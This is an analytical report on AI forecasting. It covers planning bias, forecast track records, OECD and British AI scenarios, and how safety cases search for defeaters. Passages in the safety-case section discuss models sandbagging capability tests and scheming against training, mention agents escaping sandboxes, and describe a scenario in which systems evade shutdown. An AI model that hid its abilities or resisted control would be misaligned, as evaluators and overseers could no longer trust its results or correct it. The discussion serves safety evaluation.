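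The UK Treasury requires a version of this in its guidance for public projects. Officials raise their cost and time estimates to correct for optimism bias, starting with the highest percentage in a published range for that kind of project and lowering it as they show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. For equipment and development projects, which include software, the highest percentages are 200% for costs and 54% for time, so a two-year estimate for a software project would initially be raised to about 37 months.

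An uplift also corrects for deliberate understatement, because the record of past estimates includes planners' lies as well as their mistakes. But a planner who knows the uplift in advance can lower his first estimate to offset it, so the method works best when planners make estimates the way they did before anyone corrected them.

In the thesis study, the average actual time was 1.64 times the average best estimate. A student in the next year's class who expects to need 30 days could therefore plan for about 49. This correction removes the average bias if the new class resembles the old one, but she still won't know whether she will be one of the fast students or the slow ones.

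Buehler and colleagues found this limit in a fourth study. They gave 123 students a computer assignment and asked one group to recall when they had finished similar work. Recall alone made no significant difference. Another group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that could plausibly happen. The bias disappeared in this group, whose average prediction and average result were both 7.0 days. In this group, 60% finished on time, compared with 29% in a control group.

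However, the corrected predictions were no more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the uncorrected ones, and were too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. The correction is still an improvement if being late is much worse than being early, as it is for anyone who has to have a safeguard ready by a certain date.

Past experience can also be a poor guide. The students said they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they completed this assignment several days before it, so predictions based on their usual record would have been far too pessimistic. Observers who predicted other students' finishing times made that mistake, expecting 8.5 days on average when the actual average was 6.8.

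For outsiders, the finding by Celasun and colleagues is more relevant. In many countries, a plain average of past growth beat the IMF economists' forecasts over several years, so past cases can be a better guide than detailed expert judgement to outcomes the expert doesn't control.

For AI, the difficulty is choosing the reference class. Solar power kept growing while experts predicted that it would level off, whereas air speed records stopped rising after several generations of engine. Both belong to the class of past technologies with long exponential trends, but they support opposite forecasts. A forecaster who picks one of them may only be restating what she already believed.

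### Which way AI forecasts have erred

Many of the AI predictions that people can already check underestimated how fast AI would progress. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. In an analysis written with the institute, Hadshar compared the superforecasters' predictions with a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford enough compute to train AI that transforms the economy.

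Some of the questions were about the lowest price of computing and the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports that some of the superforecasters' answers were already wrong by 2023. Records like these can only move in one direction, so forecasters who were proved wrong before the deadline must have underestimated progress. The superforecasters did worse than Cotra on some inputs, even though they made their predictions two years after her and for an earlier date.

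Cotra's model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050 with her own inputs, but 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 with the superforecasters' inputs. The superforecasters' overall views were even more conservative, so the analysis doesn't capture everything they believed. Cotra, by contrast, moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

The institute later found that the tournament's predictions about AI benchmarks had also been too low. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. This happened in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged that the median expert on a newer panel was again underestimating benchmark progress by a wide margin.

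*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction at first. When the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the pace described. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and put the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. Part of the gap was there from the start, because the scenario ran faster than the team's own median forecasts.

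They forecast faster progress for 2025 than occurred, but their later forecasts for 2026 were too slow if METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is right. That estimate was well above what they had expected based on even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the expected date for the first general AI system moved from several decades away in 2020 to around 2030 by early 2025. By July 2026 it had slipped to late 2032. This change shows only that the forecasters revised their view, and they may revise it again. Sceptics sometimes treat it as proof that the earlier date was too optimistic, but the system doesn't exist yet, so neither date has proved wrong.

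These records measure different things. The tournament's benchmark questions have definite answers, but developers also concentrate their efforts on benchmark scores. An expert can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that companies will be slow to use the models. The *AI 2027* grades cover many kinds of prediction, and the authors graded their own predictions. The Metaculus record shows only how forecasters' opinions changed.

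The forecasters who expected the least progress underestimated it, and those who expected the most at first overestimated it, as one would expect if they shared no common bias. This mixed record does not support a standard correction that moves AI dates earlier or later. It does suggest wider ranges, and it weakens any defense of a slow forecast that relies only on the claim that technologists are always too optimistic.

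### Forecasting someone else's technology

The experiments on students also suggest that outsiders' AI forecasts have no simple bias. The planning fallacy depends on having a plan, and outsiders usually don't have one. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict someone else's finishing time, 48% mentioned that person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the task. The observers' predictions were too pessimistic by 1.7 days.

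People also ignore bad scenarios partly because they think they can overcome them. Newby-Clark and his colleagues cite earlier experiments in which imagining an unwelcome outcome to a presidential election or a job search did change people's forecasts. They suspect that those results differed from their own because people had less control over the outcome. A researcher forecasting the growth of compute is more like a voter predicting an election than a student planning an essay, because she can't make the forecast come true by working harder.

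It isn't clear which AI forecasts count as optimistic. An investor may hope for fast progress, while *AI 2027* was written by people who fear it and are urging companies to slow down. If hope biased their forecasts, the dates would be too late. They may have other biases, such as a preference for dramatic stories or loyalty to a view they are known for, but a study of essay deadlines can't show that.

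A developer predicting its own work is in the same position as the students. OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a plan for its own project, as is any developer's promise to finish a security upgrade or a monitoring system by some date. The planning fallacy is a reason to expect delays in such plans. Developers also have an incentive to impress investors and reassure regulators, so outsiders should allow for strategic misrepresentation.

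It is harder to say how much to allow for this bias. Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to groups, and a company has managers whose job is to notice delays. But Buehler and colleagues cite an older study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul power station equipment. A developer's own record of planned and actual dates would be a much better reference class than either set of results, and a regulator or outside reviewer could ask to see it.

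Predictions about how well a safeguard will work have the same problem. The team that built it knows how it should work and hopes it will. If the team's worst case is like the students', it is close to an ordinary result. Asking an outsider to estimate the failure rate should help, as should a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The outsider may well overestimate the danger, as the observers overestimated delays, but that is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

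Fixed deadlines helped the students. In Buehler's second study, 81% of those with a deadline met it, although only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. Safeguards often have no such deadline. Anthropic, for example, plans to have stronger protections in place by the time AI doubles the pace of its progress, but nobody knows when that will happen. If a developer expects a safeguard to take six months and the dangerous capability to take nine, an overrun as large as the thesis students' would stretch the six months to almost ten. The safeguard would then be late even if the capability forecast were exactly right.

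## Scenario planning and the AI scenarios that include a stall

In scenario planning, a group that doesn't trust any single forecast writes a few contrasting accounts of the future and checks its plans against each one. In 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the British government both published AI scenarios that included slow progress. The OECD's scenarios range from a plateau to AI that surpasses people at most things by 2030. Even so, a measurement published three months later was probably above the fastest of the OECD's numerical paths.

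### How planners build a set

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenarios popular during the Cold War by writing out how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. He had no past nuclear wars to forecast from, so he worked through possible sequences of events.

Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he recalled that Shell's first attempt combined obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. He then separated what was already settled from what was still open, which led him to ask why oil exporters would keep raising production when they had little use for the extra money. Shell's managers were thinking about a jump in oil prices before it happened in 1973.

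*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a more mechanical procedure. It comes from the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government on science and produced its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. The office began by choosing five critical uncertainties, which are important factors that are hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each became an axis with a plausible extreme at either end, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations of extremes.

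The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that didn't make sense. For example, AI that few organisations use is unlikely to replace large numbers of workers. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office turned those five into narratives. More than 70 experts contributed.

For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, which made six axes, and scored each from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios are a tiny sample that people chose by judgement. A plan that works in all five may still fail in a plausible future that they don't cover.

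### Does it improve judgement?

Shell's experience is the best-known evidence for scenario planning, but it's weak. Wack was describing his own work, and we can't tell from one success how many other companies wrote scenarios and were surprised anyway.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, tested how scenarios changed business students' confidence ranges. A confidence range is the low and high figures between which someone expects an unknown quantity to fall. Scenarios could widen the students' ranges, but the effect depended on whether the students found the scenarios plausible and coherent.

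Most people's ranges are too narrow, so widening them usually helps, though perhaps not enough. Suppose the ranges a forecaster is 90% sure of contain the truth only half the time, and her errors follow a bell curve. If she makes every range 50% wider, they will contain the truth about 69% of the time. To reach 90%, she would have to make them 2.4 times as wide.

A detailed story can also distort judgement. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate (a geometric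 mean) was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension.

The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. AI scenarios often have this structure. "Progress slows because a war in East Asia cuts off the supply of chips" is less likely than "progress slows", yet a reader who hadn't thought of the war may find it more convincing.

Philip Tetlock found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he asked experts to break possible futures down into more detailed ones, they raised the probabilities of so many that the totals exceeded 100%. The more open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were especially prone to this.

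Schoemaker thought that planners could use one bias to offset another. If a manager has never seriously considered a stall, a story that makes it seem likelier than it is may make her estimate more accurate. But the same story will mislead someone who already overrates the chance of a stall, such as the commentators who repeatedly announced AI plateaus that didn't happen.

People who write a scenario may still not use it. Students in a study by Newby-Clark and colleagues largely ignored the worst cases they had written, but observers who read them took them into account. This is a reason to have someone other than a plan's owner test the plan against the bad scenarios.

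Little research shows that scenario planning leads to better decisions. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that it made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. But *Types of Scenario Planning and Their Effectiveness* (Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, 2023), a review of earlier reviews, found that its effectiveness was still unclear. Experiments can measure students' choices within an afternoon, but a government wants to know whether scenario planning will help it handle an event several years away. The best reason to use scenarios for AI is that they make people consider futures that a single forecast leaves out.

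### The OECD's four paths

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, combined a literature review with expert interviews, using information available up to October 2025. They concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of four paths. The OECD describes the paper as a contribution to the second *International AI Safety Report*, which gives the same broad range for 2030.

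| Path | AI in 2030 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like 2025: tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Larger models and more reasoning training stop paying off, or compute, data or investment runs short, and no breakthrough follows |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | The easy improvements run out, and investors see lower returns |
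| Progress Continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Larger training runs or new algorithms keep delivering |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Larger runs, breakthroughs and AI's growing help with its own development |

The first two paths have much the same causes in different strengths. Hobbs and colleagues add that public caution or government policy could bring about either one, which makes a deliberate slowdown one possible cause among many. Grouping the causes this way works for describing AI in 2030, but it is less useful to a planner who needs warning signs. A shortage of money should show up in financing before it affects the models, while limits in the methods would likely show up in the models first. A treaty might come without warning signs in either financing or the models.

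The historical parallel for the stall is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. The parallel for the slowdown is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. These cases show that technologies can stall or slow down, but they don't make a stall in AI more likely, especially as nobody has identified an equivalent of the sound barrier for AI.

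Hobbs and colleagues also give arguments against their own stall scenario. Researchers will probably find some useful new algorithms within five years, as they have in the past, and larger models would bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. These are good reasons to doubt a complete stop, but much weaker reasons to doubt a slowdown.

A stall could also be uneven. In a variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", general progress stops while systems keep getting better at coding and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Although an investor might call that a plateau, it should not reassure people who defend computer networks, because systems that get better at coding can also get better at hacking.

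### Nine months later

An annex to the paper converts the paths into time horizons, and this makes it possible to check them. All four begin with a doubling time of seven months. On the stalled path, the horizon stops at twice its starting length. On the continuing path, the doubling time stays the same. On the slowing path, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and on the accelerating path, 10% less time. For those last two, the time in months needed for n doublings is

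t = 7 · (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

where r is 1.3 for the slowing path and 0.9 for the accelerating one. The annex starts from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. By May 2026, nine months later, the horizon has doubled 1.24 times on the slowing path, 1.29 times on the continuing path and 1.31 times on the accelerating path.

| Path | May 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
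|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 62 minutes | 2.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Continues | 63 minutes | 4.7 hours | 15 hours |
| Accelerates | 64 minutes | 6.9 hours | 50 hours |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source, gives METR's 80% estimate for the model as 3 hours 6 minutes. That is almost three times the accelerating path's 64 minutes, and that path doesn't reach three hours until February 2027.

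Whether the set missed depends partly on where it started. The annex gives two figures for GPT-5's 50% horizon, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. METR's figure at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so "217" is probably a misreading of "2h17". The calculation seems to have used 137, because the stalled path ends at four hours for software tasks. Doubling 137 minutes gives a little over four and a half hours, while doubling 217 gives more than seven.

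The 26-minute figure is very uncertain. A reply in *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's 95% interval as 8 to 65 minutes. Starting from 65 minutes, the accelerating path would reach 2 hours 41 minutes by May 2026, only slightly below the reported value.

The two measurements also use different sets of tasks. After the first, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. If the 80% horizon rose in proportion, the path should start at about 40 minutes instead of 26. It would then reach about 100 minutes by May 2026, and the reported value would be 1.9 times the path's value instead of 2.9 times. METR's correction in March would lower this starting point and slightly widen the gap between the path and the reported value.

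An earlier result used the original tasks, so the change of tasks doesn't affect it. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, while the horizon on the stalled path never exceeds 274 minutes. If METR's central estimate is right, AI had already passed the stalled path's level for 2030 two months before the OECD published the paper. The interval for that estimate is very wide, so this isn't certain either.

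Together, the measurements suggest that progress outran all four paths, though by how much is unclear. The main reason is that every path starts at the same speed. They differ by only 12 minutes after nine months, and none allows for a pace that had already changed. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on the original tasks. It published that figure after the OECD's cut-off date, but most of the models used to calculate it had already been released by then. A path that started from 26 minutes and doubled at that rate would have reached about two and a half hours by May 2026.

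Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative and the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They show that the accelerated scenario arrives in 2027 if each doubling takes 30% less time, in 2034 if each takes 3% less, and in 2037 without any acceleration. Their projections were for 2030, and the reported value doesn't contradict their range for that year. The scenarios covered a wide range of outcomes for 2030 but only a narrow range for 2026. A set of scenarios used to track progress needs at least one in which the pace changes immediately.

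AI progress could still stall after fast growth, but at a higher level of capability. Applying the OECD's rule to the May 2026 figure gives a plateau at about six hours, compared with 52 minutes in the original stall scenario. A plan made for the original scenario would be based on systems much weaker than those that already exist.

The units are also easy to misread. In the annex, a month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, because it includes nights and weekends, while a working month is 167 hours. Similarly, the slowing path's "2 days" for software tasks in 2030 works out at roughly 60 hours, which is seven or eight working days. A reader who took it to mean two working days, or 16 hours, would think that Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, had almost reached the 2030 level by February 2026.

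### Two slow futures from the British government

The Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute, published its five scenarios in June 2026 and scored each one on all six axes. A score of 5 means the most capable AI, the widest access to it, the best security, the most use, the most job losses or the most cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
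|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows after 2028 in the first two scenarios. In Slow Burn, developers run short of compute, current designs reach their limits, and there is too little good data on specialised work. A market correction in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups and temporarily holds back growth. Surviving developers put more effort into turning existing models into products.

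In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and limits the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That lowers the value of the leading developers and sets off a wider market correction. China becomes the main supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe.

Capability is equally low in both scenarios, but AI is much more dangerous in Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, criminals and governments use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and some systems escape their operators' control and avoid being shut down. Users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and cuts in investment have held back safety research. Whether a slowdown makes AI safer therefore depends partly on what caused it and who has the models.

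Neither scenario contains a plateau. The Government Office for Science defines the lowest capability score as AI substantially better than what existed in 2026. Its first key finding is that capabilities will continue to increase, but every scenario has that outcome because of how the office defined the scale. A department that tests its plans against all five scenarios has therefore not tested them against a stall. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, does include a new "AI winter" among its five scenarios, and the Government Office for Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* included one called "AI Disappoints".

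War, scarce inputs and technical limits slow progress in the two slow scenarios. The scenarios also leave out a deliberate slowdown as a cause. Amodei called for one three months after the office published them.

The office left out British policy on purpose. If a scenario already included the government's response, a department couldn't use it to compare possible responses. In effect, every scenario assumes Britain adopts no new policy. The job losses in Transformation Economy, for example, are not a forecast of what will happen after ministers react to them.

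The exclusion is incomplete. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes intelligence partners agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the five, so the scenario appears to include a British decision to join. A department testing whether Britain should support such standards would first have to remove that decision from the scenario.

Suppose the British government wants to limit misuse by monitoring a handful of leading developers. This could work in Slow Burn, where attackers gain relatively little. It fails in Open Frontier, because many companies in many countries have capable models and Western rules have little influence over the Chinese ones. In Transformation Economy there are only two leading companies to monitor, but both are American and Britain has little leverage. In Take-Off, a partnership between the American government and leading American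 companies controls access to the best systems. The plan's success depends more on who controls the models than on how capable they are. Testing the plan only against fast and slow progress wouldn't have revealed this.

The scenarios cover some combinations poorly. Adoption is at least 4 in every scenario where capability is 3 or more. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this. None of the five scenarios has very capable AI that most organisations barely use, which would be difficult for a finance ministry counting on growth.

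### Whether to attach probabilities

Neither set of scenarios includes probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say that the future of AI is too uncertain to assign them, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict it. More generally, the Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty.

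Assigning probabilities also has a practical drawback, because managers who learn that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan for that one and stop reading the others. Wack warned that even without numbers, people who see three scenarios on a single scale tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The OECD's four scenarios have no middle one, but readers could easily treat "Progress Continues" as the forecast.

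Without probabilities, however, a planner can't decide what to prepare for first. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two equally priced measures. One saves £300 million if AI stalls and investment collapses, and the other saves £500 million if AI accelerates. The scenarios show that both would be useful, but not which is better value.

The usual answer, as the Government Office for Science suggests, is to favour measures that help in several scenarios. This works well when a measure helps in all of them. Otherwise, the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the authors happened to write. Progress slows in two of the five British scenarios and takes off in one, so a planner who counts them gives a slowdown twice the weight of a take-off. Two of the OECD's four scenarios have slow progress or none, and one has accelerating progress. Counting scenarios treats these proportions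 as probabilities, which neither team intended.

Probabilities for the narratives themselves would be misleading, because each narrative combines many details. If each of Slow Burn's six scores had a 30% chance, even assuming the ones before it had come true, the chance of all six together would be 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%. A planner who gave Slow Burn a 20% chance would really be estimating the chance of a vaguer future of which Slow Burn is one example. The British scenarios also overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix them or move from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add to 100%.

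Probabilities make more sense for simple, measurable outcomes, such as whether the 80% time horizon passes one working week by the end of 2028. Planners can score those forecasts later, though the forecasts may still be poor, as the superforecasters' 2022 predictions about AI benchmarks were. Planners can use scenarios to find weak points in a plan without assigning them probabilities.

The ministry's choice needs less than an exact probability, though. The first measure is the better buy only if a stall is at least five-thirds as likely as acceleration:

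P(stall) / P(acceleration) > 500 / 300

An official who is confident that a stall is less likely than acceleration can choose the second measure without knowing either probability. If she thinks the ratio could be anywhere from one half to three, that range includes the threshold, and more precise-looking numbers from an expert panel wouldn't settle which measure to choose. She would do better to look for a cheaper measure that helps in both cases, or to find out how much she would lose by waiting.

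Readers may supply their own probabilities when a scenario set leaves them out. Many people, for example, took the main date in *AI 2027* as a prediction. Scenario writers can reduce this by publishing the thresholds for the decisions their scenarios are meant to inform. Readers then know which judgement they are making, and outsiders can challenge it.

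## How safety cases look for their own failures

Scenario planners compare several futures, while whoever writes a safety case defends one claim, usually that a system is safe enough to use. The writer therefore has to look for futures in which that claim is false. Safety engineers have good methods for this search, but critics say developers who use them mostly find support for what they already wanted to believe. The most promising remedy is to make someone else responsible for attacking the case. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that would do this for part of its training, though not for the release or internal use of its models.

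### From hazards to residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues describe a process in which safety engineers first list a system's hazards, often in a log to track what to do about each one. The engineers then eliminate the hazards they can and make the others less likely or less harmful. A risk owner either accepts the remaining risk, called the residual risk, or pays for more protection.

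Feakins and colleagues outline an example in which a model has learned about chemical weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove every relevant text, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals sometimes fail, so it adds further safeguards. The refusal training may also have made the model more sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), and the risk owner may decide to accept that risk. Because this risk is a side effect of a safeguard, a developer that listed hazards only once would miss it.

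British regulators expect owners to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", that is, to reduce them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This standard helps with catastrophic risks, where multiplying probability by severity doesn't work. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, and nobody could release a model that might conceivably cause it.

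Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that carmakers and aircraft makers have standards for how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but AI developers have none. Without such standards, someone has to judge what is reasonable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

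### The argument as a tree

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Barrett and colleagues use a template for cyber risk by Goemans and colleagues. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The branches end in claims that evidence can support directly, such as that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.

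Feakins and colleagues complain that the template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument, using invented details for illustration. In their sketch, the developer would detect a novel attack within a day, revise its safety case, and take the model offline within a day of finding that the top claim no longer held. The whole process would take at most seven days. They suppose that no past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and conclude that an attack that used AI wouldn't either.

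Each step also needs a side-claim, an assumption without which the lower claims don't support the higher one. The seven-day limit, for instance, holds only if there are no delays between detecting the attack, revising the case and shutting the model down. Writing out the side-claims gives a reviewer more claims to challenge.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the link between them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, attackers have sometimes exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone noticed, which is evidence against the claim that monitoring would catch every novel attack within a day. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. A successful shutdown drill shows that staff can follow the emergency procedure, but not that executives would order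 an expensive shutdown. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a discovery that the team running the drill did not report its failed attempts.

The weakest part of the sketch is probably the $1 billion figure, because losses from attacks that people carried out without AI are not an upper limit on the damage an AI system could do in a week.

### A model that scores badly at hacking

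Suppose a developer claims that its model can't seriously help with a cyberattack, because the model scored below an apprentice on a set of hacking tasks. Three defeaters apply to almost any argument of this kind.

| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation: the testers didn't get the model's best work | Undermining | A separate team adds training, better tools and more attempts, and scores stay low |
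| The tests are unlike real use | Undercutting | People with realistic skills attack realistic targets, and having the model doesn't help them |
| The model behaves differently when tested | Undermining | The model does just as badly when nothing suggests a test, and other kinds of evidence agree |

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. Testers have to try harder at this than seems necessary, because attackers may have data that the testers lack and may modify the model in ways the developer can't see. Even a good estimate of the model's capabilities holds only until someone builds better tools.

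Tests can differ from real use because an average score hides a particular strength. A model that fails nine out of ten hacking tasks might still be excellent at finding software flaws, which would seriously help an attacker who can do the rest. The developer may also have unintentionally chosen tasks that the model was likely to fail. In an example from Barrett and colleagues' checklist of defeaters, a developer notices that its first choice of task was particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

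Low scores are much less informative if a model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer starts out 80% sure that the model can't help an attacker. A model that can't help always gets a low score, and the test exposes 90% of the models that can. A low score then raises the developer's confidence from 80% to 98%. If capable models hide their ability half the time, the same score raises it to only 88%.

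More tests of the same kind would add little, because a model that hid its skill once would probably do so again. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, has a formula for this:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence for a claim adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone but likely if the claim is true. A second low score isn't surprising after the first, so it adds little. If researchers had a reliable way to find hidden skills by examining the model's internal workings, a negative result from that would add much more.

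A developer that can't answer the sandbagging defeater can stop claiming that its model is incapable of the harm and argue instead that its safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. OpenAI may already have to do this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which it defines as capability that could open up unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. This evidence is a rebutting defeater, and if it is correct, better tests can't support the claim that the model is incapable.

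### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to determine whether a safety case should be believed. The developer builds the argument for safety, searches for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

A safety case sets out its logic before assigning any numbers. Its deductive steps can use only two rules: claims that are each true are true together, and if together they imply a higher claim, that claim is also true. Evidence can't prove a claim with certainty, so it has to meet a threshold that suits the danger of the system. It also has to raise the developer's confidence substantially. If the developer was 90% sure before a test and 91% sure after it, its final confidence comes almost entirely from what it believed beforehand.

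If a defeater turns out to be right, the claim it attacks becomes false or "unsupported", and so does everything that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. A claim also stays unsupported if nobody can settle whether the defeater is right. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't dismiss sandbagging merely because nobody has caught the model doing it. However, the developer may record a minor doubt as residual instead of resolving it, and in practice the developer often decides which doubts are minor.

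Residual doubts can be especially hard to assess for AI. Developers can't test a model for types of attack nobody has thought of, so the cyber template relies on monitoring for them after release. If monitoring might detect an attack late, the developer has to estimate the resulting risk, which depends on how much harm an unknown attack would do. Barrett and colleagues see no clean solution and suggest putting more weight on resilience to unforeseen attacks.

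#### Probabilities for the lowest claims

Confidence in a claim is different from any probability the claim states. A developer might claim that the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is below 1% and be 95% confident in its argument for that claim. Weaker claims are easier to be confident in, so a high confidence figure means little unless the reader knows what the developer claimed.

Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities from a panel of 50 simulated experts. Each was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of everyone's answers and revised their estimates for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from Metaculus, the forecasting website, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's human forecasts did.

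They then used the panel to estimate how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold up. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%, including the claims that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down (67%) and that aggregated scores miss real capabilities (68%). The eighth, that a model schemes and resists the training meant to reveal its abilities, received 19%.

Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is reproducible, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The narrow range of the seven estimates suggests that the panel could barely distinguish between those defeaters. The model's knowledge ended in October 2023, so the 19% estimate does not reflect the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandboxes in 2026.

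#### Passing doubt up the tree

Once the lowest claims have probabilities, there are two ways to work out the confidence in the claim above them. If the claims are independent, the developer can multiply:

P(C) = P(W) · P(S₁) · … · P(Sₙ)

W is the side-claim and each S is a supporting claim. The alternative is to subtract the sum of the doubts from 1, where each doubt is 1 minus the probability of a claim. This is exact only when no two claims can be false at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say it is exact when the doubts are independent. Otherwise it gives a lower bound, whether or not the claims are independent.

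In the seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues use illustrative figures of 60% for detecting the attack, 90% for revising the case and 80% for the shutdown. If the side-claims are certain, multiplying these figures gives 43%, while adding up the doubts (40%, 10% and 20%) and subtracting the total from 100% gives 30%.

Five independent premises, each 95% likely, are all true with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Dependence can move this figure in either direction.

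| How the five premises fail | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 75% |
| Independently | 77% |
| All together in 4% of cases, otherwise independently | 91% |
| Always together | 95% |

Each premise is 95% likely in every row. An argument that needs all five premises is more likely to hold when they tend to fail together, because the failures then occur in fewer cases.

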